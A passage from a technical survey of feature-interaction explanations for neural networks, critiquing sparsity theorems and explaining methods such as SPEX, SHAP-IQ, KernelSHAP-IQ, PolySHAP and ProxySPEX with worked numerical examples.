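Later papers overstate the theorem. Ren, Zhang and colleagues say the bound grows like n^ξ/τ, with ξ between 1.9 and 2.2 in practice, and leave η out of the formula. If ξ stands for p + δ, then δ contributes nearly as much as p. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* cites the theorem as proof that an output decomposes into only 50 to 150 interactions, but the theorem contains no such number.

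### A counterexample with nine features

A simple rule meets all three assumptions but still isn't sparse. Suppose a model has ten features and outputs 1 if at least one of the first nine is visible and 0 otherwise, so the tenth has no effect.

No AND effect involves all ten features, so M = 9 holds. The average output is 0.9 with one feature visible and 1 with two or more, so it never falls. The third assumption holds with p = 0.16, far below the values required for the language models. Effects of the same order all have the same sign, so they don't cancel, and |η(k)| = 1 for every order from one to nine.

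This model nevertheless has 511 AND effects, each +1 or −1, so half of all possible effects have the maximum size. The theorem still holds, because δ can be about 2, which makes the bound 10,220, or 20 times the actual number of effects. But meeting the assumptions, with an ordinary p and no cancellation, doesn't guarantee a short list of effects.

Ren, Gao and colleagues discuss wide ORs as an exception and say that these ORs break the cap on order. With M set to 9, an OR of all ten features does break the cap, but an OR of nine features does not.

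### The 2026 version

Zhang, Ren and Lou replace the three assumptions with two criteria and allow OR effects as well as AND effects, so the nine-feature rule becomes a single effect. They rescale the output so that it is 0 on the blank input and below 1 on the full input. Writing v̄(k) for the average output with k features visible, the criteria are:

- *Monotonicity*: v̄(k) rises with k.
- *Smoothness*: |v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n for some constant C.

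The smoothness criterion limits how quickly the benefit of one more feature can change. With ten features and C = 1, the criterion is fairly loose, because that benefit can change by up to 0.1 from one step to the next, which is about as much as the average benefit. Zhang, Ren and Lou found that most inputs to their models satisfied both criteria.

Their bound on the number of effects larger than ε is

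U = M/(ηε).

Each order has one AND sum and one OR sum. Here M is the smallest total absolute value these sums can have while keeping every average within ε of the network's, so it is different from the cap on order. The coefficient η is again a ratio, the total absolute value of the sums by order divided by that of the separate effects.

Suppose the output rises by 1 in total, ε is 0.02, and M is about 1, which is close to its minimum. Zhang, Ren and Lou measured a mean η of 0.376 for language models, which gives a bound of 133 effects, and a mean of 0.247 for image classifiers, which gives 202. At η = 0.1, the bound is 500. They found η above 0.1 for over 96.6% of inputs to the language models and over 86.9% of inputs to the image classifiers.

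As with the earlier theorem, much depends on η, and they acknowledge that they measure it and don't derive its distribution. The measured values may not mean much, because if all 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers, η for the raw AND effects would be about 0.5, higher than in the real networks. This happens because effects of the same order share many outputs. For example, all the pair effects include v(∅) with a plus sign, so an unusual value of v(∅) shifts them all in the same direction. A value above 0.1 therefore doesn't distinguish a trained network from a list of random numbers.

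The bound M/(ηε) may also fail, depending on the numerator of η. If the numerator is M, then M/η is the total absolute effect, and the bound is again that total divided by the threshold ε. If the numerator comes from the effects that the search found, it can be larger than M, and M/(ηε) could then be too low to be a guaranteed maximum.

Zhang, Ren and Lou estimated how large M usually is by drawing 10,000 random sequences of averages that met the two criteria for each choice of n, C and ε, and taking the 95th percentile of M. The result shows that M is small for most such sequences, but it doesn't rule out a large M for some, and the sequences that trained networks produce may not resemble random draws.

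The assumption of limited cancellation is probably least safe for high-order effects. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* reports that, in two image classifiers, light pruning removed mostly high-order interactions, about half positive and half negative. The positive and negative effects it removed offset each other by 96%. That figure combines all orders, so it can't be converted directly into η.

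### How strong the counts are

The empirical finding of sparsity doesn't depend on either theorem. Zhang, Ren and Lou ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 text prompts and 100 motorbike samples through their networks to get the averages of 10.2 to 79.1 salient effects mentioned earlier. Sparsity hardly changed across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, so it doesn't seem to be limited to small networks.

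Several aspects of the procedure help keep these numbers low. The researchers chose the phrases by hand. The counts involve at most ten features, and the tests of the two criteria involve at most thirteen. Most importantly, the search minimises the total absolute effect. Dividing this total by ε gives an upper limit on the number of salient effects, so the search lowers that limit directly, whatever network produced the outputs.

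Zhang, Ren and Lou got an R² of 0.997 from the 100 largest effects and a constant. This is better evidence, because a search can't make 100 effects fit a thousand arbitrary numbers. The typical error is about 5% of the standard deviation of the outputs. The best 100 Fourier coefficients of 1,024 random outputs would give an R² of only about 0.43, so the networks' outputs under masking are very far from random.

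Still, 100 effects are a lot for 1,024 outputs, and more so for the 3D shapes, which have only 512. Ten features form 55 sets of one or two features, so 100 effects would be enough to include every single-feature and pair effect. If a fit limited to single features and pairs also reached 0.99, the result would mainly show that the network is close to a low-order model, and picking out a few special combinations would have contributed little to the fit. Comparing the two fits would need no new runs of the network.

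The R² also pools all inputs, so those whose output varies widely under masking count for much more than the rest. A poor fit on inputs whose output barely changes would hardly lower it.

A close fit also doesn't show how the network reaches its answers. Ren, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a simplified stand-in model can match a network's outputs without using the same inference patterns. They cite Cynthia Rudin, who warns that inaccurate after-the-fact explanations are harmful when the stakes are high, and Ghassemi and colleagues, who call relying on them in medicine a false hope. Ren, Zhang and colleagues argue that this criticism doesn't apply to interactions because they are sparse, match the network's output on every masked input and recur across inputs. Recurrence is the strongest of these reasons because a fit to one input can't produce it, but the comparisons between inputs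 and between models described earlier have their own problems.

### Random outputs and untrained networks

The arithmetic of the AND transform gives a baseline for counts such as 29 or 51. If the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers, roughly 650 of the 1,023 AND effects would exceed 5% of the largest one. The real counts are more than ten times lower. The baseline leaves out the error terms that Ren, Gao and colleagues used to remove noise of up to 4% of the distance between v(N) and v(∅), but such a small tolerance would make little difference to random outputs, which vary so much.

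Random numbers are an easy baseline to beat, however, because any function that changes gradually as features disappear will have fewer large effects, even if it has learned nothing. An untrained network is a better comparison because it has the same architecture, features and masks as the trained one.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues followed several image, text and 3D-shape networks through training. Before training, medium-order interactions made up most of the total strength. In the first phase of training, medium and high orders shrank towards zero while low orders grew. Later, the networks gradually learned higher-order interactions again, starting around when the gap between test loss and training loss began to widen. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* likewise finds that strength falls steadily with order in well-trained networks but bulges at medium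 orders in overfitted ones.

These results suggest that the concentration in low orders comes from training and not just from the method, since the method is the same throughout. But they don't show how sparse an untrained network is, because the researchers rescaled the strengths at each stage, leaving only the distribution over orders. The curves would look just as different even if the network had 50 salient effects both before and after training.

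*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) derives the medium-order bulge by treating an untrained network's effects as Gaussian noise with the same variance at every order. Total strength then peaks at the middle orders because they have the most sets. Ten features, for example, have 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. If this model is right, untrained networks aren't sparse at all, and they differ greatly from trained ones. Counting the salient effects in a network with random weights, using the same threshold and search as for trained networks, would test this directly.

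### Outputs that are not sparse

Ren, Gao and colleagues list several kinds of output for which sparsity fails. The table covers some of them, using ten features and only AND effects, and also includes a threshold rule that isn't on their list.

| Output | Does the average ever fall? | Non-zero AND effects | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, depending on whether the number of visible features is odd or even | Yes | 1,023 | 1,024 |
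| Sine wave, with each feature adding 90° | Yes | 768 | 32 |
| 1 if at least five features are visible | No | 638 | 126 |
| 1 if any of nine features is visible | No | 511 | 1 |

Parity, in the first row, is the worst case for AND effects, though a single Fourier coefficient describes it. Ren, Gao and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. It reached 100% accuracy on its 1,000 training strings. Its p was between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with about 1.2 for the language models. This confirms that a task can badly violate the third assumption, but they don't report the network's number of interactions. They consider parity untypical of classification, which is reasonable when it involves ten features at once.

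Small irregular errors are a more common problem, and neither theorem's assumptions about averages rule them out. Suppose each of a model's ten features adds 0.1 to the output, and every output has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average with five features visible combines 252 outputs, so its error is only about 0.0006, and the averages still rise almost in a straight line. Yet about 700 AND effects would exceed 2% of the total rise, because the alternating sums used to compute them amplify the errors.

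Ren, Gao and colleagues say that noise violates the cap on order. With M = 9, though, the cap excludes only the ten-feature effect, and hundreds of spurious lower-order effects remain. Here, the error terms in the search keep the explanation short. A tolerance of 2% would absorb nearly all of this noise. Sparsity in practice therefore depends a good deal on the tolerance, which the 2026 bound includes but the 2024 theorem doesn't.

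**Periodic outputs.** A sine-wave output can still have sparse interactions if each feature moves the input only a short way along the wave. If each feature adds 90°, the output runs through 0, 1, 0 and −1 as features appear, and the effects grow to 32. If each adds only 9°, the output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the single-feature effects are about 0.16, and the pair and triple effects are about −0.004.

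This gentler sine wave also has tiny non-zero effects at every order from two upwards, without any training. It is a counterexample to the claim by Ren, Gao and colleagues that most effects below the threshold are exactly zero. They argue that only unrealistically elaborate training could make 2ᵏ outputs add up to something tiny but not zero. Any smoothly curved response is likely to have such effects, so it is safer to describe the discarded effects as small than as exactly zero.

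Ren, Gao and colleagues suggest treating a wide OR, such as "any of these patches is blue sky", as a single concept and removing it before looking for AND effects. The later method does essentially this by searching for OR effects as well as AND effects.

For the rule that needs at least five visible features, the OR list is shorter than the AND list but still has 386 non-zero effects. The rule's average output never falls as more features become visible, so it passes the test that most of the passages passed. The other criteria exclude it. The average is 0 with one feature visible and 1 with five, which no value of p allows, and the sudden jump requires C to be at least 10. A softer threshold could satisfy both criteria. A classifier might well use this sort of rule, for example by calling a review positive once enough of its phrases are favourable.

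## Recovering sparse interactions with designed masks

A 100-word review can be masked in 2¹⁰⁰ ways and contains about 75 million sets of exactly five words, so even listing the candidate interactions takes a lot of computation. But 27 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of those sets. If a hundred of them account for nearly all of the model's output, a few thousand well-chosen questions could in principle identify them all. The difficulty is choosing masks so that the answers can be read from the model's outputs.

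### Adding effects together on purpose

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues recover AND effects by running the model on a small, structured selection of masks, so that each measurement is the sum of a known group of effects. In signal processing, this mixing is called *aliasing*. It is usually a nuisance, but if only a few effects are large, many groups contain just one large effect.

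Suppose a model has six features, a to f, and four non-zero AND effects: 2 for c, 3 for a and d, −4 for b and e, and 1 for b and f. In the first round, c, d, e and f stay visible while a and b vary, which takes four runs. The outputs are 2 with both masked, 5 with only a visible, −1 with only b visible and 2 with both visible. Applying the AND formula to these four numbers gives four sums:

| Sets in the group | Sum | Large effects in the group |
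|---|---|---|
| neither a nor b | 2 | c |
| a but not b | 3 | a and d |
| b but not a | −3 | b and e, b and f |
| both a and b | 0 | none |

To find out which set produced the 3, we repeat the four runs with one more feature masked. Masking d removes the 3, while masking c, e or f leaves it unchanged, so the set is {a, d}. In the third group, masking e changes −3 to 1, and masking f changes it to −4. A single effect would either stay the same or vanish, so this group must contain more than one effect.

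A second round, which varies c and e instead, separates the two effects. The group with e but not c sums to −4, and the repeats show that this is the effect of b and e. Subtracting −4 from the first round's group leaves 1, and its repeats now show that this is the effect of b and f. This subtraction is called *peeling*. The two rounds use 29 of the 64 possible masks, all chosen in advance. This reduction is modest but grows quickly with the number of features.

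### Group testing

Masking one extra feature at a time takes n repeats, so K effects need on the order of K·n masks. Group testing reduces this number when each interaction involves few features. The method goes back to 1943, when Robert Dorfman pointed out that pooling soldiers' blood samples would reduce the number of syphilis tests. A pooled sample is positive if at least one soldier in it is infected. Similarly, masking a pool of features removes an AND effect if the pool contains at least one of the effect's features. About t·log n suitable pools are enough to identify a set of at most t features.

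Forming the groups also requires pools of features. With 1,000 features, 97% of the possible three-feature interactions include none of ten chosen features, so varying those ten would leave almost every effect in one group. Half of the interactions include at least one feature from a pool of about 206, so varying a pool of that size spreads the effects across groups much better.

Kang and colleagues prove that a number of masks proportional to K·t·log n is enough to recover K effects of order at most t, given three rounds and suitable pools. The chance of failure shrinks as K grows. In a simulation without the limit on order, they perfectly recovered 100 effects among 1,000 features. The fraction of masks they report implies that they used roughly 100,000 of about 10³⁰¹ possible masks.

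### Why this was hard to use on real models

The theorem assumes that the large effects are at random, unrelated locations. In the simulation just described, a typical interaction involved about 500 of the 1,000 features, far more than the two words in an interaction like "never fails". Real interactions also tend to overlap, because words that interact in pairs often appear together in triples. The paper acknowledges this overlap and suggests that a better algorithm could exploit it.

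Their evidence that real models are sparse is also weaker than it looks. For inputs with about 20 features, they found that a few thousand of the million AND effects were enough for an R² close to 1. But they chose those effects by order, starting with the smallest sets. Twenty features have 1,351 sets of order three or less, including the empty set, so the finding mostly shows that low-order effects are sufficient.

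Noise is the larger obstacle, because alternating sums amplify it. With eight pools, the sum for effects that touch all eight combines 256 outputs, so the standard deviation of its error is 16 times that of a single output's error. Small nonzero effects also cause trouble, since each group contains many of them.

Choosing masks at random instead of designing them doesn't help. In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) consider two nested sets, the larger with one extra feature. A mask can tell their effects apart only if it hides the extra feature and shows all the others in the set. To meet a standard condition for sparse recovery, each feature should be visible in only about 16% of masks. At that rate, about one random mask in 1,800 can distinguish a set of four features from a set of five, and about one in 17 million can distinguish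 nine from ten.

Their own algorithm chooses each mask based on the previous outputs. It splits the possible sets into smaller and smaller groups and drops any group whose effects sum to zero. It needs about K·t·log(n/t) masks, without assuming that the effects are at random locations. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can reduce this number by more than a factor of about log K. They tested the algorithm on digital circuits and metabolic networks, where the outputs are exact counts and no effect is negative.

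A neural network has neither advantage. Handling noise remains an open question, and the algorithm also requires that effects never cancel within a group. The running example 2·(a AND b) + 3·(b OR c) breaks that condition. The sets that contain b but not a have effects of 3 (for b) and −3 (for b and c). These sum to zero, so the search would discard both. This is a serious restriction for language models, because any redundancy between features produces AND effects of opposite signs.

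### SPEX: grouping Fourier coefficients

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, still uses designed collisions but replaces AND effects with Fourier coefficients, the weights of parity functions. Kang and colleagues made this change mainly to reduce noise. With 256 outputs, each group sum becomes an average of the signed outputs, so independent errors shrink by a factor of 16 instead of growing. The signal also shrinks, but much less than the noise does. For example, an AND effect of three features becomes eight coefficients, each an eighth of its size.

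Take "Her acting never fails to impress" and an idealised model with two rules. It adds 1 if "never" and "fails" are both visible or both masked, and subtracts 1 otherwise. It also adds 2 if "impress" is visible and subtracts 2 if not. Among 64 Fourier coefficients, only two are non-zero: 1 for {never, fails} and −2 for {impress}. (The second is negative because a visible feature counts as −1.)

First, choose two random sets of words, say A = {Her, never, fails, impress} and B = {Her, acting, fails, to}. Then run four masks:

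| Visible words | Output |
|---|---|
| none | −1 |
| those in A | 3 |
| those in B | −3 |
| those in exactly one of A and B | 1 |

The Fourier transform of these four outputs gives four sums. Each coefficient's group depends on whether its set shares an odd or an even number of words with A and with B:

- even with both: (−1 + 3 − 3 + 1)/4 = 0
- odd with A only: (−1 − 3 − 3 − 1)/4 = −2
- odd with B only: (−1 + 3 + 3 − 1)/4 = 1
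- odd with both: (−1 − 3 + 3 + 1)/4 = 0.

"Impress" is in A but not in B, so its −2 appears in the second group. "Never" and "fails" are both in A, but only "fails" is in B, so their coefficient appears in the third. Each group covers 16 sets, and we can't tell from four runs alone which set in a group is responsible.

To identify the sets, one repeats the runs with some words *flipped*, that is, hidden where they were visible and visible where they were hidden. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped words, and otherwise stays the same. Flipping "impress" turns the −2 into 2 and leaves the 1 unchanged. Flipping "never" or "fails" turns the 1 into −1. Flipping each of the six words in turn identifies both sets and takes 28 masks in all.

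SPEX uses b random sets instead of A and B, which gives 2ᵇ masks and 2ᵇ groups. These sets are the rows of a random matrix of 0s and 1s called the aliasing matrix.

### Decoding a group with an error-correcting code

SPEX flips sets of features taken from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, because flipping every feature separately would again take n repeats. Each repeat provides one bit, which records whether the unknown set shares an odd number of features with the flipped set.

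Normally, a sender transmits a message with some check bits, and the receiver uses the check bits to repair errors. Here the message is a list of n bits that marks the features in the unknown set. SPEX has only the check bits, so it fills in the list with zeros. This is nearly right for a small interaction, since a set of three features makes only three of the zeros wrong. The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, a standard decoding procedure, then corrects these errors.

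The code corrects up to t errors in total, and Kang and colleagues set t to 5. A set of k features is therefore certain to decode if at most 5 − k check bits are wrong, which allows four wrong bits for a single word and none for a set of five. A bit is wrong when noise or smaller coefficients in the same group outweigh the largest one. SPEX improves on this somewhat by trying alternative values for the least certain bits, those where the group's sum was close to zero.

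A decoded set must also belong to the group it came from, and its pattern of signs must closely match the repeated measurements. When b is 8, a wrong set would pass the first check only about once in 256 tries. SPEX then estimates the coefficient by correcting the signs and averaging over the repeats.

SPEX uses three independent aliasing matrices. When it decodes a coefficient in one, it subtracts that coefficient from its groups in all three and tries to decode those groups again. The paper calls this *message passing*. It is the same peeling as in the first example, except that SPEX averages estimates from several groups and may revise them later.

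This leaves a short list of Fourier coefficients, whose sum predicts the output for any mask. The earlier formulas convert the list to AND effects, OR effects or interaction indices. For the idealised sentence, they give AND effects of 4 for "impress", −2 each for "never" and "fails", and 4 for the pair, with a constant of −1.

### How many masks it takes

With C aliasing matrices, SPEX needs about C·2ᵇ·t·log₂ n masks, or roughly 25,000 for C = 3, b = 8, t = 5 and n = 100. The exact number is higher because BCH codes come only in certain lengths. The code for 100 features has 40 flipped sets, and the unflipped runs add one more, for a total of 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 masks.

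| Features | Masks, b = 4 | Masks, b = 6 | Masks, b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 1,008 | 4,032 | 16,128 |
| 93–215 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 467–973 | 2,448 | 9,792 | 39,168 |
| 974–1,992 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

SPEX needs only about a third more masks for 1,000 features than for 100. On short inputs, it can use more masks than exist. Eleven features have only 2,048 possible masks, and at b = 8, running every mask takes fewer model runs than SPEX for inputs of up to 14 features. SPEX's masks don't depend on earlier outputs, so they can all be run in parallel.

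### Results on three datasets

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, using 160 film reviews with words as features. They also tested it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, using 100 questions each from the HotpotQA and DROP datasets. HotpotQA questions require combining information from several Wikipedia articles, and the features were sentences. DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and the features were words.

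For comparison, they ran three methods that score single features (LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values) and three interaction indices (Faith-Banzhaf, Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor). They measured R² on 10,000 new random masks per input. The table gives selected results at b = 8.

| Dataset and number of features | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
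| Reviews, 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | too slow |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

The perfect score on the shortest reviews is weak evidence for SPEX, since most of them have fewer possible masks than SPEX's budget. An index that lists every set does about as well as SPEX on inputs short enough to make this practical, and slightly better on HotpotQA. SPEX is most useful on longer inputs, where listing every set is impractical. It beats single-feature scores in every comparison on these inputs, though the margin can be small on DROP.

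SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients in the shortest reviews but only 82 in the longest. R² also fell as reviews got longer, so SPEX may well have missed many small coefficients, and the lower count doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier treats long reviews more simply.

R² also depends on the choice of test masks. A random mask of a 1,000-word review leaves about 500 words visible, with a standard deviation of about 16. A high R² therefore means the approximation is accurate on half-masked reviews, not necessarily on reviews with one or two words missing. SHAP's R² fell to −17 on the longest reviews partly because its scores are meant to add up to the output on the full input. Almost all of SPEX's masks also hide about half the words, so computing AND effects from its coefficients means extrapolating to nearly blank text.

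The removal test stays closer to the original input. The researchers used each method to predict which few features would change the output most if removed, then masked those features. For inputs with 32 to 63 features, SPEX did better than every other method on DROP and HotpotQA, and about as well as second-order indices on the reviews. For longer inputs, it did better than the single-feature methods.

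HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. For the ten strongest interactions, the researchers measured the share of sentences in each one that were labelled. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap at every number of masks tested. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. These results are encouraging, but the labels mark what a person needs to answer the question, and a model can reach the same answer in another way.

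### Where SPEX fails

Kang and colleagues report that SPEX often beat linear models even at the small budget of b = 4, but a later comparison by the same group, Butler and colleagues, was less favourable. They gave each method between 2 and 8 times n·log₂ n masks, which is at most about 5,300 for 100 features. SPEX was competitive in R² with a LASSO on single features only near the top of that range. In the removal test, it beat the LASSO on only one of four datasets, the film reviews, even with the largest budget. Their alternative, ProxySPEX, fits decision trees to the outputs and needs roughly a tenth as many masks as SPEX.

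SPEX also fails if too many coefficients are large. With b = 8, there are 256 groups per matrix. If 100 large coefficients fall into them at random, each has a 68% chance of being alone in its group for a given matrix, and a 97% chance of being alone for at least one of the three matrices. With 1,000 large coefficients, these chances drop to 2% and 6%, so peeling has very few isolated coefficients to start from.

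High-order rules cause both kinds of trouble. An AND of ten words has 1,024 Fourier coefficients, each 1/1,024 of its size, and 386 of them belong to sets larger than five. Erginbas and colleagues say they returned to the AND basis because the number of coefficients grows this way. An explanation can also miss a rule that decides the model's answer to the original prompt with hardly any loss of R², because a random mask shows all ten words only once in 1,024 times.

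## Estimating interactions with regression and tree models

One can draw masks at random instead of designing them in advance, as SPEX does. One then fits a simple model to the outputs and computes that model's interactions. This usually takes fewer runs, but the explanation will lack any interaction that the simple model can't represent or doesn't learn.

### Direct sampling

The simplest estimator fits no model. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices are weighted sums of the outputs, so they can be estimated by sampling masks and averaging the weighted outputs. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) shows that the weight of the output v(T) in the score of a set S depends only on the sizes of the two sets and of their overlap, so each run contributes to the estimate for every set. An older method, which unmasks features in random order, uses each run for only a small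 share of the interactions.

In the three-word model 2·(a AND b) + 3·(b OR c), the Shapley interaction index of a pair is the sum of the model's outputs over all masks, each weighted by +1/2 or −1/2. The weight is positive if the mask keeps both words of the pair or neither, and negative if it keeps only one. When the mask keeps only a and c, the output is 3, which adds 1.5 to the score of the pair (a, c) and subtracts 1.5 from the scores of the other two pairs.

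These estimates are unbiased (right on average) but can be very noisy. If all eight masks are equally likely, a single draw estimates the score of a and b as plus or minus four times the output. The true score is 2, and the standard deviation of the estimate is about 13. Averaged over 10,000 draws, the estimate would still have a standard deviation of 0.13, although running each of the eight masks once gives the exact score.

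The noise depends on the size of the outputs, not the interactions. Adding 100 to every output would leave the interactions unchanged but raise the standard deviation to about 400. SHAP-IQ therefore subtracts v(∅) first. It also runs the model on all the smallest and largest masks when the budget allows, and samples only the rest.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on 50 film-review excerpts of 14 words, short enough to compute the exact scores. SHAP-IQ was more accurate than the random-order method for the Shapley interaction and Shapley–Taylor indices, but less accurate than regression for Faith-Shap. On a synthetic model with 30 features and 50 AND effects, it did better than regression. In one comparison on real models, the researchers got better results by leaving out the random samples and using only the masks that SHAP-IQ evaluates exhaustively. This biases the estimate, but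 the reduction in noise outweighed the bias.

### Regression on interactions

KernelSHAP, a widely used way to estimate Shapley values, fits one number per feature by weighted least squares. The natural extension gives a number β(S) to every set of up to k features and minimises

Σ over sampled T of w(T) · (v(T) − Σ over S⊆T with |S|≤k of β(S))²,

while requiring the numbers to add up to v(N) − v(∅). The weight w(T) allows for how likely the sampling was to pick T. With every mask included and the Shapley weights, the solution is Faith-Shap.

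Regression avoids much of the noise of direct sampling. If the model is a sum of single-feature and pair effects, regression recovers them exactly from a sufficient set of masks, however large the outputs are. The three-word model has six such effects, and the six masks that show one or two words are enough to recover them.

The difficulty is the number of terms. There are C(n, k) sets of k features, which is close to nᵏ/k! when n is large. A hundred words form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million sets of four. An ordinary regression needs at least as many masks as terms, so fitting all terms up to triples would take at least 166,750 runs of the model. Solving the regression also becomes slow, since the time grows with at least the square of the number of terms.

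Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) adapt regression to the Shapley interaction index in *KernelSHAP-IQ*. They prove that the index also solves a least-squares problem for pairs, and they support the same claim for larger sets with numerical tests. For pairs, the fitted model adds up the visible features' Shapley values, then subtracts half the interaction score of every pair with one feature visible and the other masked.

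In the three-word model, the Shapley values of a, b and c are 1, 2.5 and 1.5, so the first prediction for a alone is 1. This mask separates a from b, whose pair score is 2, and a from c, whose pair score is 0. Subtracting half the sum of these scores gives 0, the correct output. For b alone, the prediction is 2.5 − (2 − 3)/2 = 3, where −3 is the pair score of b and c. This is also correct.

In one example, a model predicted a high price for a house in California, and the Shapley values attributed this to both longitude and latitude. When pair scores were included, latitude's own positive effect disappeared, and the high price was attributed to the combination of longitude and latitude, which places the house in San Francisco.

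*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) fits interactions to estimate Shapley values more accurately. Its regression can include any chosen list of interactions, which keeps the number of terms below the number of masks. The method then divides each fitted interaction equally among its features.

They also prove that with *paired sampling*, which runs each sampled mask together with its complement, KernelSHAP gives exactly the same Shapley values as a regression that includes every pair. A mask and its complement split the same pairs, so the pair correction above is the same for both and cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. The paired regression uses only that difference. Paired sampling therefore gives the Shapley values the benefit of the pair terms without fitting them, but estimating the pair scores still requires fitting those terms.

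Adding triples improves the Shapley values. In tests on 15 models, it gave the best results on several inputs with few features. With 60 or more features, the budget allowed only a small fraction of the triples, and the improvement was modest.

### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, replaces the regression with decision trees, which don't need a list of candidate interactions. It works as follows:

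1. Draw masks at random, with each feature as likely to be visible as masked, and run the model on them.
2. Fit *gradient-boosted trees* to the outputs. Each tree predicts an output by asking a series of questions about which features are visible, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Cross-validation, which tests the trees on masks held out from fitting, selects their number, depth and learning rate.
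3. Convert the trees to Fourier coefficients.
4. Keep the largest coefficients. In the review and image-captioning tasks, about 200 were enough to match the accuracy of a much longer list.
5. Optionally, refit the remaining coefficients to the original outputs by regression, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

A single tree can represent the whole three-word model. It first splits on whether b is visible. If b is masked, it splits on c and predicts 0 or 3. If b is visible, it splits on a and predicts 3 or 5.

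The conversion starts at the leaves, where the predictions are, and works back to the first question. At each question, it combines the coefficients of the "masked" and "visible" branches. For each set of features, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients becomes the set's new coefficient, and half their difference, masked minus visible, becomes the coefficient of that set plus the feature tested. In the example, the b-masked branch has an average of 1.5 and a coefficient of −1.5 for c. The b-visible branch has an average of 4 and a coefficient of −1 for a. Combining them gives the model's exact Fourier coefficients: (1.5 + 4)/2 = 2.75 for the empty set, (1.5 − 4)/2 = −1.25 for b, −0.75 for both c and the pair b and c, −0.5 for a, and 0.5 for the pair a and b.

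ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with a tenth as many model runs. The saving in time was smaller, about threefold for film reviews and fivefold for image captions, because ProxySPEX also has to fit the trees. Across four datasets, its R² was on average about 15% to 25% higher than that of a LASSO on single features, and the gap widened as the number of masks grew.

### The hierarchy among interactions

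Trees can find interactions in data with hundreds of features because they split on one feature at a time. After a tree splits on one word, it can detect that another word matters more in one branch than in the other. This works well if large high-order effects come with large lower-order effects of the same features, a pattern that Butler and colleagues call hierarchical.

To measure how often subsets of important interactions are also important, researchers ran SPEX on film reviews and image captions until R² exceeded 0.9, then took the k largest Fourier coefficients. For each coefficient, they removed one feature at a time from its set and checked whether the smaller set was also in the top k. The average share that passed, called the *direct subset rate*, was above 80% for every k they tried. A stricter measure, which requires every subset to be in the top k, fell somewhat as k grew.

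A high rate is easy to get because single-feature sets pass almost automatically. Removing their only feature leaves the empty set, whose coefficient is the average output and is usually large. In the paper's example, the top sets are ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, and the rate is 87.5% even though only one of the pair's two members is in the list.

The Fourier basis also creates hierarchy by itself. A single AND of three words has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset, so its direct subset rate is 100%. In the AND basis, the same rule is one third-order effect with no lower-order effects. An OR of three words also has a direct subset rate of 100%, although its AND effects include lower-order ones. The high rates therefore suggest that the models' rules resemble ANDs and ORs more than parities. They are weaker evidence that words which matter together also matter separately.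 The resemblance is still useful, because trees can learn ANDs and ORs much more easily than parities.

### Pruning attention heads

Features can also be components of the model instead of parts of the input. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the model on multiple-choice questions about US history. In each of three experiments, the features were the 96 heads in three consecutive layers, near the start, middle or end of the network. They masked a head by setting its output to zero, and v(S) was the model's accuracy on 120 questions with only the heads in S active in those layers.

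For each group of layers, running 5,000 random selections of heads took about two and a half hours. The fitted function was then used to choose which heads to keep. On the other 111 questions, models pruned with ProxySPEX were consistently more accurate than those pruned with a LASSO or with the best of 5,000 random selections.

This is a good practical test, since an explanation that missed important interactions should lead to a worse choice of heads. But with 111 questions, an accuracy between 60% and 70% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The experiment also covers only one model and one school subject.

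ProxySPEX attributed more of the variation to interactions in the later layers, especially those between heads in the same layer. This may reflect how the heads work together, but it may also depend on the masking, which scaled up the remaining heads in each layer to make up for the missing ones. The effect of removing one head therefore depended on how many others were missing from the same layer.

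### Reading interactions from the leaves

ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, also fits boosted trees but skips the Fourier coefficients. A leaf with prediction c applies when all the features in some set R are visible and all those in another set L are masked. As a formula, it is c times the product of x over R and of (1 − x) over L, where x is 1 for a visible feature and 0 for a masked one. Multiplying out the brackets gives AND effects. These are the leaves of the tree for the three-word model:

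| Leaf | Prediction | AND effects |
|---|---|---|
| b masked, c masked | 0 | none |
| b masked, c visible | 3 | 3 for c, −3 for b and c |
| b visible, a masked | 3 | 3 for b, −3 for a and b |
| b visible, a visible | 5 | 5 for a and b |

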